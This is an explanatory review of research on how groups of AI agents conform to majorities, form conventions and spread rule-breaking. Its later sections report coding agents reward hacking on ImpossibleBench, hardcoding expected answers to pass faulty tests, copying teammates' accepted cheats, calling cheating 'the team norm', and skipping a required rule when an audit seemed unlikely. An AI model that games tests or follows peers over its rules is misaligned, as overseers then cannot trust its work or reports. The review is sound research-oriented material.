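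The scripted tests don't show how agents that can answer correctly on their own would form a wrong majority. It could start with a mistake that the copies share, with whichever agent writes first in a shared record, or with committed agents that an attacker has added. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, in which five live copies agreed on a wrong answer far more often than five independent ones did, suggest that an attacker isn't necessary. But the debates used a small model and questions that it often gets wrong, so they are weak evidence that capable agents would abandon answers they get right alone.

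Models conform less on subjects they know. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on MMLU, conformity ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent between models. The more accurate models conformed less, while size made no difference. De Marzo and colleagues expect conformity to grow as models become more capable, because larger models in the same family tended to have a higher β, the strength of the pull towards the majority. That tendency was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared. Both findings can be right. A capable model can check a science answer for itself, which gives it a reason to resist the majority. On a question of values it has only its bias, and it may read the list of other agents more accurately and so follow the majority more closely.

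### Following the crowd or repeating the text

Hu and Qu question whether models respond to a majority at all. They tested six small models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When six inserted lines just repeated "The answer is B", with no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers, more than when the same lines came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on. Attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised the rate only about 13 points above the version with no speaker. Naming an option that did not exist had little effect, which suggests the answer had to be plausible.

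A good part of what researchers call conformity may be a response to repeated text. That doesn't make groups of agents safer, because a list of 49 other agents' choices is also repeated text, but it's less clear what counts as a majority. Hu and Qu found that repeating one line could be more persuasive than adding new speakers. An agent that writes the same claim six times in a shared record might therefore have as much influence as six agents that each write it once, and a formula based on the number of agents wouldn't account for this.

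Conformity also depends on how the other speakers are described. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models seven wrong answers, and the models conformed in 13.3 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 17.4 per cent when the prompt described the peers as AI assistants like the model itself. Bellina and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with models giving less weight to "chatbots" than to unspecified participants. The results may differ because Soffer and colleagues told the model that it belonged to the same group as its peers. Software that introduces agents to one another as teammates could strengthen conformity in the same way.

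An agent that gives in to its peers can still have the knowledge it started with. In Ni and Zou's example, a model has to work out that the Sagrada Família is in Spain before it can name the capital, Madrid. Its peers all answer "Rome", and neither they nor the model ever mention Spain. Ni and Zou checked for the unspoken country, or other linking fact, using the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. They scored how often the linking fact ranked among the top 100 candidates, minus how often an unrelated fact did. Among agents that had given in, the score was 0.85 in one model, 0.22 and 0.24 in two others and only 0.03 in the fourth. When they hid the agent's own earlier answer, the score was between 0.25 and 0.43 in all four models.

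Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief, but it means that agents can state the group's answer while still computing the first step towards their own. An overseer who counts stated answers would then overestimate how much the agents agree.

### What "misaligned" means here

In AI safety, "misaligned" usually describes a system that acts against what people intend or value. De Marzo and colleagues instead call a group misaligned if it ends up on the opposite side from the one it would reach if its members started evenly split. In this sense, a group that leans towards pizza but gets stuck on pasta is misaligned, and so is a group whose members lean towards a harmful position but whose majority keeps them on a harmless one.

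Most of the 100 pairs are political positions on which reasonable people disagree. A few have a factual side, such as believing in climate change or being sceptical of it, but none involves helping with anything dangerous. The experiments tested which of two labels agents leaned towards and never tested whether agents would refuse a request. They therefore don't support De Marzo and colleagues' statement that a group pushed to the other side would systematically deviate from human values. They also don't support Dolan's description, in his article on the research, of groups adopting stances that oppose their "built-in safety training".

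The formula implies that weak leanings are the easiest to override. Groups are most likely to get stuck on pairs with a bias near zero, where the model hardly prefers either option and ending up with the "wrong" one matters very little. Safety training is supposed to produce strong preferences. If a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack corresponds to a bias of 1 or more, no majority of its copies could sustain the practice of helping, but at a bias of 0.3 a group could get stuck doing so. The study includes no measurement that would show which is the case.

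The researchers also did not measure how the agents behave alone. They estimated h from the replies of agents whose prompts already listed others' opinions, and took it as the agent's individual preference. That may be a fair approximation, but a model could answer differently without those opinions in its prompt. Flint et al. studied groups whose agents meet in pairs, and measured the agents' preferences before any contact. Some of those groups also settled on the option that their members had initially disfavoured.

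The researchers also created the bad majorities in the tests, by choosing a one-sided starting split, although Dolan attributes these majorities to early interactions. A group that starts evenly split could move towards the bad position by chance, but this is likely only when the bias is very small.

### Agents that can think, remember and argue

The experiment probably made agents more likely to follow the majority than they would be in many real projects. The researchers turned reasoning off in the Qwen3 models and in Gemini, and set it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini. When Soffer and colleagues let their models reason step by step, conformity to wrong answers fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent.

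However, reasoning helps only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a right answer when their peers were wrong, and how often they accepted a right answer from peers. Reasoning improved resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of correct ones by 9.6 on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It made no clear difference to either on subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA and SimpleQA, models that reasoned resisted wrong peers more but also ignored correct ones more. Simply instructing a model to stand firm usually had the same effect. A model choosing between two political labels has nothing to work out, so we have no good reason to assume that reasoning would have freed the stuck groups.

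Whether agents remember their own views may make a larger difference. De Marzo's agents never saw their own current opinion, so they had no position to defend. Ni and Zou found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89 per cent when it could not. A group of agents that remember their own views could be much harder to push to the wrong side, although the same memory might also make them slower to leave it. Agents that begin each session with an empty history and read a shared record are closer to De Marzo's.

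The agents also couldn't give reasons. Allowing them to might help a dissenter persuade others with a good argument, or help a member of the majority persuade them with a bad one. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, adding a one-line justification to the wrong answer made it slightly more persuasive, while stating it with great certainty made it less persuasive.

A smaller problem is that the software discarded any reply that did not match one of the two options and left the agent's opinion unchanged. An agent that declined to take sides on abortion might be considered the best behaved, but it would still count as a supporter of its starting position, and its abstention would help keep the starting majority in place. Real projects can have the same problem if their software records silence as consent.

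### How much of the safety claim survives

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual models doesn't guarantee collective safety. This is correct as a claim about guarantees, because an agent can prefer one option when its peers are evenly split but reliably choose the other when most of them have chosen it. A group of such agents can stay on the second option once most of them have adopted it. The studies of factual questions show that models also give up correct answers under similar pressure. Testing an agent only by itself doesn't rule this out.

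These studies do not test the stronger claim that groups of agents will abandon the restraints they learned in safety training. Both preprints from De Marzo's team had yet to pass peer review in August 2026, according to Dolan, but peer review would not settle that claim. Testing it would require repeating the experiment with a harmful request in place of the political labels, using agents that would refuse the request when asked alone.

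De Marzo's results suggest that a developer can learn a good deal about a simple group by testing one agent, provided that the test includes peers who have already chosen the wrong option. He and his colleagues obtained the S-curve by showing individual agents different lists and recording their replies, and the limit they calculated from it predicted which groups would stay stuck. These results qualify what he also told Dolan, that testing models one at a time reveals little about how they will behave as a group.

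## Does the size of the group change what it settles on?

De Marzo and colleagues looked for stuck majorities only in groups of 50, where every agent could read everyone else's current choice. Another team varied the number of agents from 2 to about 10,000 in a game where agents meet one partner at a time and never see the whole group. Larger groups were more predictable in that game, and some settled on a word that smaller groups of the same model did not favour.

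### The naming game

Researchers have used the naming game since the 1990s to study how a population can come to share a word when nobody is in charge. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play it. The software draws two agents at random from the group and gives both the same list of words. Each agent picks one without knowing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the picks match and lose 50 if they differ. The software then draws another pair. An agent's memory holds its picks, its partners' picks and its points from only the last five rounds it played.

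The prompt gives each agent the goal of collecting as many points as it can. It describes a game between two players, so the agent cannot know that its partner changes or that a larger group exists. Agents get no reward for agreement across the group. They also have to state their pick before their reasons, which largely rules out the step-by-step reasoning that reduced conformity in some of the tests described earlier.

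Ashery and colleagues published how often a Llama 3.1 70B agent picks the letter Q or M after different short histories, so we can follow a small group through its first rounds. The table shows four hypothetical agents that each play once per round. Their picks in round 1 are close to coin flips, and the table shows one possible result. For later rounds, it shows each agent's most likely pick.

| Round | Pair | Picks, with their probabilities | Points for each |
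|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents 1 and 2 | Q (49.2%) and M (50.8%) | −50 |
| 1 | Agents 3 and 4 | M (50.8%) and M (50.8%) | +100 |
| 2 | Agents 1 and 3 | M (95.1%) and M (99.0%) | +100 |
| 2 | Agents 2 and 4 | Q (99.5%) and M (99.0%) | −50 |
| 3 | Agents 1 and 4 | M (100%) and Q (84.1%) | −50 |
| 3 | Agents 2 and 3 | M (84.8%) and M (99.9%) | +100 |

After one round, an agent whose letter worked repeats it 99.4 per cent of the time, and an agent whose letter failed drops it 97.3 per cent of the time. Agents 1 and 2 therefore swap letters after their mismatch. Agent 1 now matches agent 3, but agent 2 plays Q against agent 4, which is still playing M. Agent 4 then gives up M, although M had worked for it once. By round 3, the other three agents are playing M.

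Agent 2's last pick shows how a group can acquire a preference that its members lacked at the start. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it goes back to M with a probability of 84.8 per cent. If the two letters were swapped, an agent in the same position would go back to Q with a probability of only 45.1 per cent. An agent with this mixed history therefore prefers M, although an agent with an empty memory has no measurable preference between the two letters.

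### Conventions that no single agent prefers

In the main experiment, groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters. With all four models, each group agreed on one letter. Groups using three of the models did so by the fifteenth group-wide round of play, while those using Llama 2 70B, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents still agreed when Ashery and colleagues increased the group size to 200 or offered the whole alphabet. With the whole alphabet, they consistently settled on A, which the agents already preferred before interacting with one another.

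The results for Q and M are more surprising, because individual agents showed no significant preference between them. Ashery and colleagues ran 40 groups of each model, starting with empty memories. They then tested how firmly a group holds a convention by filling every agent's memory with one letter and adding committed agents that always pick the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the whole group switch.

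| Model | First picks that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

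The evidence for a group preference is overwhelming in the three Llama models. It is weak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the split was 26 to 14, because fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Claude was also the only model whose groups gave up one letter as easily as the other, as one would expect if they had little preference.

These preferences do not seem to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B without that training, using two random strings of letters and digits in place of Q and M. The model had no initial preference between the strings, but by its second round it picked one of them 63 per cent of the time.

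Ashery and colleagues cite experiments in which people played a similar game and the critical mass was about 25 per cent. Claude's figure is close to this, but the others run from 0 to 67 per cent, and at 67 per cent the committed agents are no longer a minority. A group of Llama 3.1 agents that starts on Q moves to M without any committed agents. The human figure would therefore not help a developer estimate how many committed agents could take over a group. The developer would need to know the model and which option the group currently holds, because the Llama groups were much easier to move towards the letter they already favoured.

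The table's figures are also approximate. For three of the models, Ashery and colleagues counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds of play across the group, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time. The Llama 3 test used a larger group than the others, a memory of three rounds instead of five, and three runs per condition instead of ten. Below the critical mass, the group settles into a mixture instead of returning to full agreement, because the committed agents keep using their own letter.

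### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions arise spontaneously. They found that the experiment's code includes a rule from the classic naming game, under which two agents that match discard every other word they know. This makes both agents more likely to use the matched word again. They argue that the rule makes agreement trivial.

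Barrie and Törnberg's larger objection is that the models' training data probably includes descriptions of such games. If so, an agent might recognise the game and reproduce the expected outcome, and an observer could not distinguish that outcome from a convention that formed through play. Replacing the letters with random strings would not help, because the game's structure would still be recognisable. To test whether models recognise the game, they described it to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised it as a coordination game and correctly identified repeating a move as the best choice after a match. Fewer predicted where the whole group would end up.

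In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the discarding rule as a standard part of the game. They point out that it treats all words alike, so it can't explain why groups prefer some words to others. Flint et al. later gave a better answer to the objection by testing agents with a memory that drops only the oldest round to make room for the newest. Failed rounds stay in memory along with successful ones, and almost all the groups still agreed.

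To address the larger objection, Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every model answered one player. In a two-player game, the best strategy is to keep the first word that works. If every agent did this, different pairs would keep different words and the group would never agree. The groups did agree, so the agents must have adapted to later partners. Ashery and colleagues add that if agents were following a memorised script, they would not give way to committed agents, and Llama 3.1 groups would not abandon Q unprompted.

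The reply shows that agents respond to what happens in the game, but it doesn't show that they owe nothing to the literature. Matching whatever recent partners have picked is also a well-known strategy in published work on conventions. Agents that had learned it there would converge, and they would give way to a large enough minority. Barrie and Törnberg's objection therefore still counts against calling the conventions spontaneous, and against using the agents as stand-ins for people. (People can be affected in a similar way. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.)

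The objection is much weaker against the preference for M. A paper on coordination games gives no reason why M should beat Q, and different models favour different words. A model cannot have copied the result from an earlier study, but the preference may still come indirectly from training, since Flint et al. suggest that patterns in the training text contribute to the biases of individual agents.

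It would matter to an overseer if agents followed their peers only when they recognised a textbook game with points and payoffs, because most work doesn't look like one, but it matters little whether they do so because they have read about conventions. The experiment with the letters k and z suggests that majority-following is more general, since its prompt contained no game, partner or reward. But it could not show whether preferences also develop through interaction outside the naming game, because its agents had no memory.

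### From 2 agents to 10,000

Flint et al. then used the naming game to study group size. Three of the four researchers also wrote the 2025 paper, so the study extends that work but is not an independent replication. The agents chose between the two words in each of eleven pairs with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". All agents in a group were copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B or Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

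Running thousands of live agents for hundreds of rounds would be very expensive, so Flint et al. simulated them. This was possible because an agent's pick in this game depends only on its memory, which holds up to five rounds. A round between two agents with two words can go four ways, so a memory has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. Flint et al. measured how likely each model was to pick each word in every state, then had the simulated agents draw their picks from those probabilities.

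The results for large groups therefore come from simulations, not from thousands of working agents. In their preprint, Flint et al. compared the stored probabilities with live replies from Phi-4 for 64 memory states. They found a significant difference in four, about as many as chance would produce. In the three cases they compared, live and simulated groups also ended on each word about equally often. Both checks are good evidence for the method within the game.

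In groups of 24, playing the game changed the models' initial preferences in three ways. Llama agents initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" even more often. They had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". They initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents showed the same three patterns with the same pairs.

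All four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", so the words alone don't determine the result. The way agents respond to their memories must account for much of the difference. In a simpler mathematical version of the game, where each agent's bias stays fixed whatever it remembers, groups can amplify a preference but cannot create or reverse one.

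Flint et al. call this gap between individual and group preferences "misalignment", but the words are only labels in the game, so none of these outcomes is harmful in itself.

The gap usually widens as the group grows. For GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", the results were as follows.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
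| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Once groups reach a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White".

### Why luck matters less in a large group

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can put one word into most agents' memories, and the group agrees on it within a few rounds. In a large group, lucky matches for the two words largely cancel each other out, leaving the agents' average response to their memories, which pushes every such group toward the same word.

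A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each agent first picks one of the two words at random, and that the group then moves towards the favoured word unless fewer than 48 per cent of the first picks were for it. With 10 agents, the favoured word loses 38 per cent of the time. With 100 agents it loses 31 per cent of the time, with 1,000 about 10 per cent, and with 10,000 about 3 times in 100,000.

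The calculation may also explain why the necessary size differs so much between word pairs. In a group of N agents, the typical random deviation from an even split is 0.5/√N. If the dividing line is a distance d from the even split, chance will rarely push a group across it once three such deviations are smaller than d, which happens when N exceeds (1.5/d)². That takes about 5,600 agents for a line 2 percentage points away, but only about 56 for a line 20 points away. In the real game, the dividing line separates combinations of memories rather than simple percentages, but the same reasoning applies.

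Flint et al. describe the limit of an infinitely large group, where luck plays no part, with one equation for each memory state k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The first term counts the agents that leave this state by playing another round, and the sum counts those that enter it. In the sum, x_i x_j is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the meeting leaves the first agent in state k. When the two terms are equal for every state, the shares stop changing. This normally happens only when one of the two words fills every agent's memory.

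Such an agreement is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. In the preprint's calculations for GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs. The same large GPT-4o group would therefore settle on "African" if its agents started with empty memories, but stay on "White" if their memories already contained only "White". A large Llama group would switch from "White" to "African". Predicting what a large group will settle on therefore also requires knowing where it started. This matches the earlier finding that a majority can persist against its members' leanings, although here the agents never see the majority.

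Some large groups never agree. Large groups of Llama agents keep using both "less" and "more" because agreement on either word is unstable. They also failed to settle between "old" and "young".

### What a small test can miss

A group of a thousand GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" would settle on "African" every time. A developer who ran 20 groups of three would expect about 12 to settle on "African" and 8 on "White". That split is hard to tell from coin flips, so the developer might reasonably conclude that the agents have no preference.

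The error can also go in the other direction. Llama groups favour "gay" over "straight" only when they have at least six agents. A developer who tested single agents and groups of up to five would see a preference for "straight", or at least none for "gay". Testing more groups of these sizes would only make the developer more confident in the wrong forecast.

No single group size is large enough for every case, so adding a safety margin would not solve the problem. A group of 100 would show what larger Llama groups do with "short" and "tall", but not what larger QwQ groups do with "Black" and "White". A result for one model or word pair also cannot be applied to another.

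At least in this game, the behaviour of individual agents can be used to predict the outcome for a group of any size. Flint et al. could calculate that outcome once they had measured a model's picks for all 1,365 memory states. Testers can't list every possible history of an agent that reads documents and writes code, so they would have to sample histories or run groups of several sizes, including the size they intend to use.

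Flint et al. also tried a version in which agents gave each other brief reasons for their picks. Preferences still emerged and grew with group size, though more tests are needed to find out whether they could also reverse. All the groups consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Groups that mix models, or whose agents work mainly with a few neighbours, could behave differently.

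### Why the largest groups agree in one experiment and not in the other

De Marzo's groups stop reaching unanimity above a critical size, but in the naming game even groups of thousands usually agree. The most important difference between the two settings is probably how much each agent has to read. De Marzo's agents read a list that grows with the group, and most models follow the majority less closely when the list is long. An agent in the naming game reads about five rounds at most, whatever the group's size. Flint et al. also see this as the essential difference.

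The two teams also measured agreement differently. De Marzo and colleagues required unanimity, while Flint et al. counted a group as agreed once 98 per cent of its recent pairings matched, which can happen with about 1 per cent of agents using the other word at any time. This doesn't fully explain their different results. A group of 1,000 that keeps to a split of 978 to 22, as De Marzo's formula predicts for β = 2, would match in 95.7 per cent of pairings. That would fall short of Flint et al.'s threshold but pass the 95 per cent threshold that Ashery and colleagues used in their tests with committed agents.

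The experiments also tested different things about size. De Marzo and colleagues cancelled out any preference for a name because they wanted to know whether a group agreed at all. Flint et al. left such preferences in place to see which word the group would settle on. The agents in Flint et al. also had a memory and a reward for matching, while De Marzo's had neither. The findings are therefore compatible, but neither team varied only what the agents could see, so the explanation is likely but unproven. Itkin found that an exact tally removed GPT-4o's decline with group size, which supports the explanation.

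Real projects can resemble either experiment. If every agent reads a shared record in full, the amount to read grows with the group, as it did for De Marzo's agents. If the software shows each agent only the last few entries, the amount stays the same as the group grows, and there may be no size at which agreement breaks down. A developer who shortens the record to save money could then make it easier for a very large group to settle on a single practice, good or bad. Neither experiment tested this prediction, which is based on both.

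## Do rule-breaking habits spread among agents that work together?

The agents in the experiments with letters, opinions and words had no task to complete, and no instruction ruled out either option. Agents that write code have rules to follow and tests to pass. When these conflict, some agents resort to reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested whether agents learn reward hacking from one another.

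The work is a single-author preprint, but Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in writing before running it. The figure of 20,111 agents is a count of model sessions, so an agent that worked for three rounds is counted three times. About four fifths of the sessions used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench, a published collection in which one test for each problem expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbade changing or bypassing the tests, or writing special cases for the test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents could therefore be honest by reporting the fault or by submitting correct code that failed one test. Those that cheated typically wrote code that recognised the faulty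 test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The labels therefore contradicted the instructions, because correct code was always rejected while code that cheated could be accepted.

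### Where the first cheats came from

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the software accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and did not read it, 4 of 68 cheated. Working in a team did not produce the first cheats. Vaid calls them spontaneous, and nobody did plant them, but the sentence had given the agents a definition of success that conflicted with the rule.

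### One cheat is enough

In later rounds of the same experiment, 94 per cent of agents cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent if it contained only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the record's effect, because the live agents filled it themselves. A problem that tempts agents to cheat in the first round is likely to tempt them again in the second, whatever they read in between.

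Another experiment avoids this difficulty, because Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent would see.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large and, unlike in majority-following, most of it comes from the first cheat. In a further experiment, the record showed unlabelled code from six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and 61 of 80 agents cheated too. De Marzo's formula, with a majority force of 2, gives an agent only about a 6.5 per cent chance of joining the one who cheated over the five who were honest. But the formula describes a choice between equally attractive options, whereas cheating helps an agent pass the test, so a bad practice of this kind can spread while it is still rare.

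Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. In a Google DeepMind case study, one of 100 agents found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library in 27 minutes, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

### Rejections, audits and warnings

Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat because it was labelled "accepted", and tested this by showing them the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it most often when it was labelled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labelled "rejected". In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 per cent still did when Vaid added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible.

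Replacing the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code didn't stop the cheating either. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34 per cent) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. This experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so it's unclear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. In other experiments, the rate with an empty record was 6 per cent without the sentence about acceptance and 44 per cent with it. The result is good evidence that a lot of cheating can continue under accurate review, but weaker evidence that seeing rejected cheats caused it.

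Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the software had accepted a cheat than afterwards. After reading a chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 per cent if it was labelled "accepted". In the experiment with one cheat among six teammates, one warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. An honest agent's note explaining why it had aborted made almost no difference when it was in an accepted record (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it). A chat message in which the cheater recommended its own approach made no difference either.

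### Permission or a copied method?

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may indicate that the group or its software tolerates cheating, or it may simply show how to cheat, with code that passes a test no correct solution can pass.

The method can't fully explain the spread, because the same code spread more when it was labelled "accepted". Permission can also lead agents to cheat when they haven't been shown a method, since 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading only the sentence about acceptance. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives this less weight than the label experiments because a model's reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

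Other results suggest that seeing how to cheat matters more than seeing that cheating is permitted. When agents working alone were shown an anonymous snippet containing a working cheat, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Saying that the snippet came from a teammate whose work had passed did not raise the number further. Removing the labels from an accepted record, but keeping the sentence about acceptance, only reduced the number of agents that copied it from 81 of 84 to 74. Agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which permission can't easily explain.

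A cheat in the record probably draws an agent's attention to a method it could have found by itself, rather than teaching it a skill it lacked. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, and in the first round of the team experiment, 133 agents cheated without seeing an example.

Vaid also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for the pattern of activity that appears when a prompt says cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the model scored 0.49 when its context included a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it included the same cheat without the label. The confidence intervals overlap, and even the unlabelled cheat scored well above zero, so this measure does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

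Agents may also be responding to what benefits them. In one experiment, the record showed six honest teammates whose code had all failed the faulty test. It contained no cheating to copy and no sign that anyone approved of it, but 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. The "accepted" label is similarly ambiguous, because an agent can infer from it both that the software tolerated the cheat and that the cheat worked. The line about the audit both withdrew the approval and announced a penalty. To separate approval from benefit, an experiment would need a cheat that passes but that the project's owner condemns, or one that the owner approves but that brings no benefit.

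*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) suggests that information about consequences can be enough to lead some models to break a rule. In the study, 12 models had to choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification, which nearly doubled the price. When the rule was a plain command, ten of the models obeyed it every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small, five models still always complied, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 34 per cent of the time. Descriptions of how other agents had fared, such as escaping an audit, also led to many violations. Models don't need to be shown how to pick the cheaper supplier, so a copied method can't explain the violations. The other agents existed only as text in the prompt, so the study tested responses to reported conduct, not behaviour in a live group.

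If agents copy a cheat mainly because it seems permitted, correcting its label should prevent most of the copying. But if they copy it mainly because the record shows them how, the cheat has to be removed from the record, which Vaid did not test.

### Where the habit stopped

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because a model that can diagnose the fault can easily return a fixed answer for one input. The five OpenAI models and two small open models that Vaid tested all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. A team of Opus 5.5 agents would presumably not have started or continued a chain of cheating, at least on tasks like these.

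The habit also depended heavily on the conversation in which it formed. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record of a first problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. Restarting an agent therefore seems to remove most of the effect, as long as the new agent doesn't open a record that still shows the old cheat.

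The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12 per cent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

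On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so none of these agents had picked up the cheat earlier and then dropped it. The group sizes imply that the figures of 30 and 12 per cent come from four networks each, all working on the same problem. A cheat can spread through a network of this size, but two problems are too few to estimate how often it would.

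### A teammate that only talks about cheating

Agents in Vaid's teams could read a teammate's code. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether a chat message is enough to spread rule-breaking. They formed 420 teams, each with three live agents of the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each live agent had a different problem, so they couldn't copy one another's solutions, and each problem had one faulty test.

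After all the live agents had run their tests, the scripted teammate either wrote that it had hardcoded the expected value and that "everyone does it", wrote that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained this in its report, or stayed silent. The table shows how often the live agents cheated.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
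| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The cheating teammate raised the overall rate by only 3.3 points, and the honest one lowered it by 7.2. Both effects are statistically significant, but they come largely from DeepSeek. With a silent teammate, five of the seven models were either at 0 per cent or above 80 per cent, so their rates had little room to change in at least one direction.

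The instructions help explain the high starting rates. Agents read that their three previous attempts had failed and that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. This wording resembles the sentence that led 30 of Vaid's 68 single agents to cheat. The instructions also banned editing the test file but didn't mention hardcoding, so an agent that hardcoded the answer ignored the specification without breaking an explicit rule.

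The models also differed in how early they wrote the expected answer into their code. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so before its first test run in 86 per cent of cases, and its agents never opened the teammate's message. Only 20 per cent of the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had done so that early. Ozer and colleagues did not predict this pattern, but it is a plausible reason why messages changed some models' behaviour and not others'.

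The message also affected how agents justified cheating. Among those that cheated, 13.7 per cent described it as normal practice after hearing from the cheating teammate, compared with 3.4 per cent when the teammate said nothing. Some called it "the team norm" after a single message from one teammate. The judges who coded these statements agreed only moderately, but a human coder who checked a sample found an even larger difference.

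Cheating did not clearly spread among the live agents. Only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything, because they were instructed not to discuss their tasks. Among DeepSeek agents whose live teammates did post, 30 of the 46 that read a post cheated (65%), compared with 15 of the 25 that read none (60%). These samples are too small to rule out an effect. Cheating was also less visible than in Vaid's study, where the software published every submission automatically. In these teams, a cheat stayed private unless the agent mentioned it.

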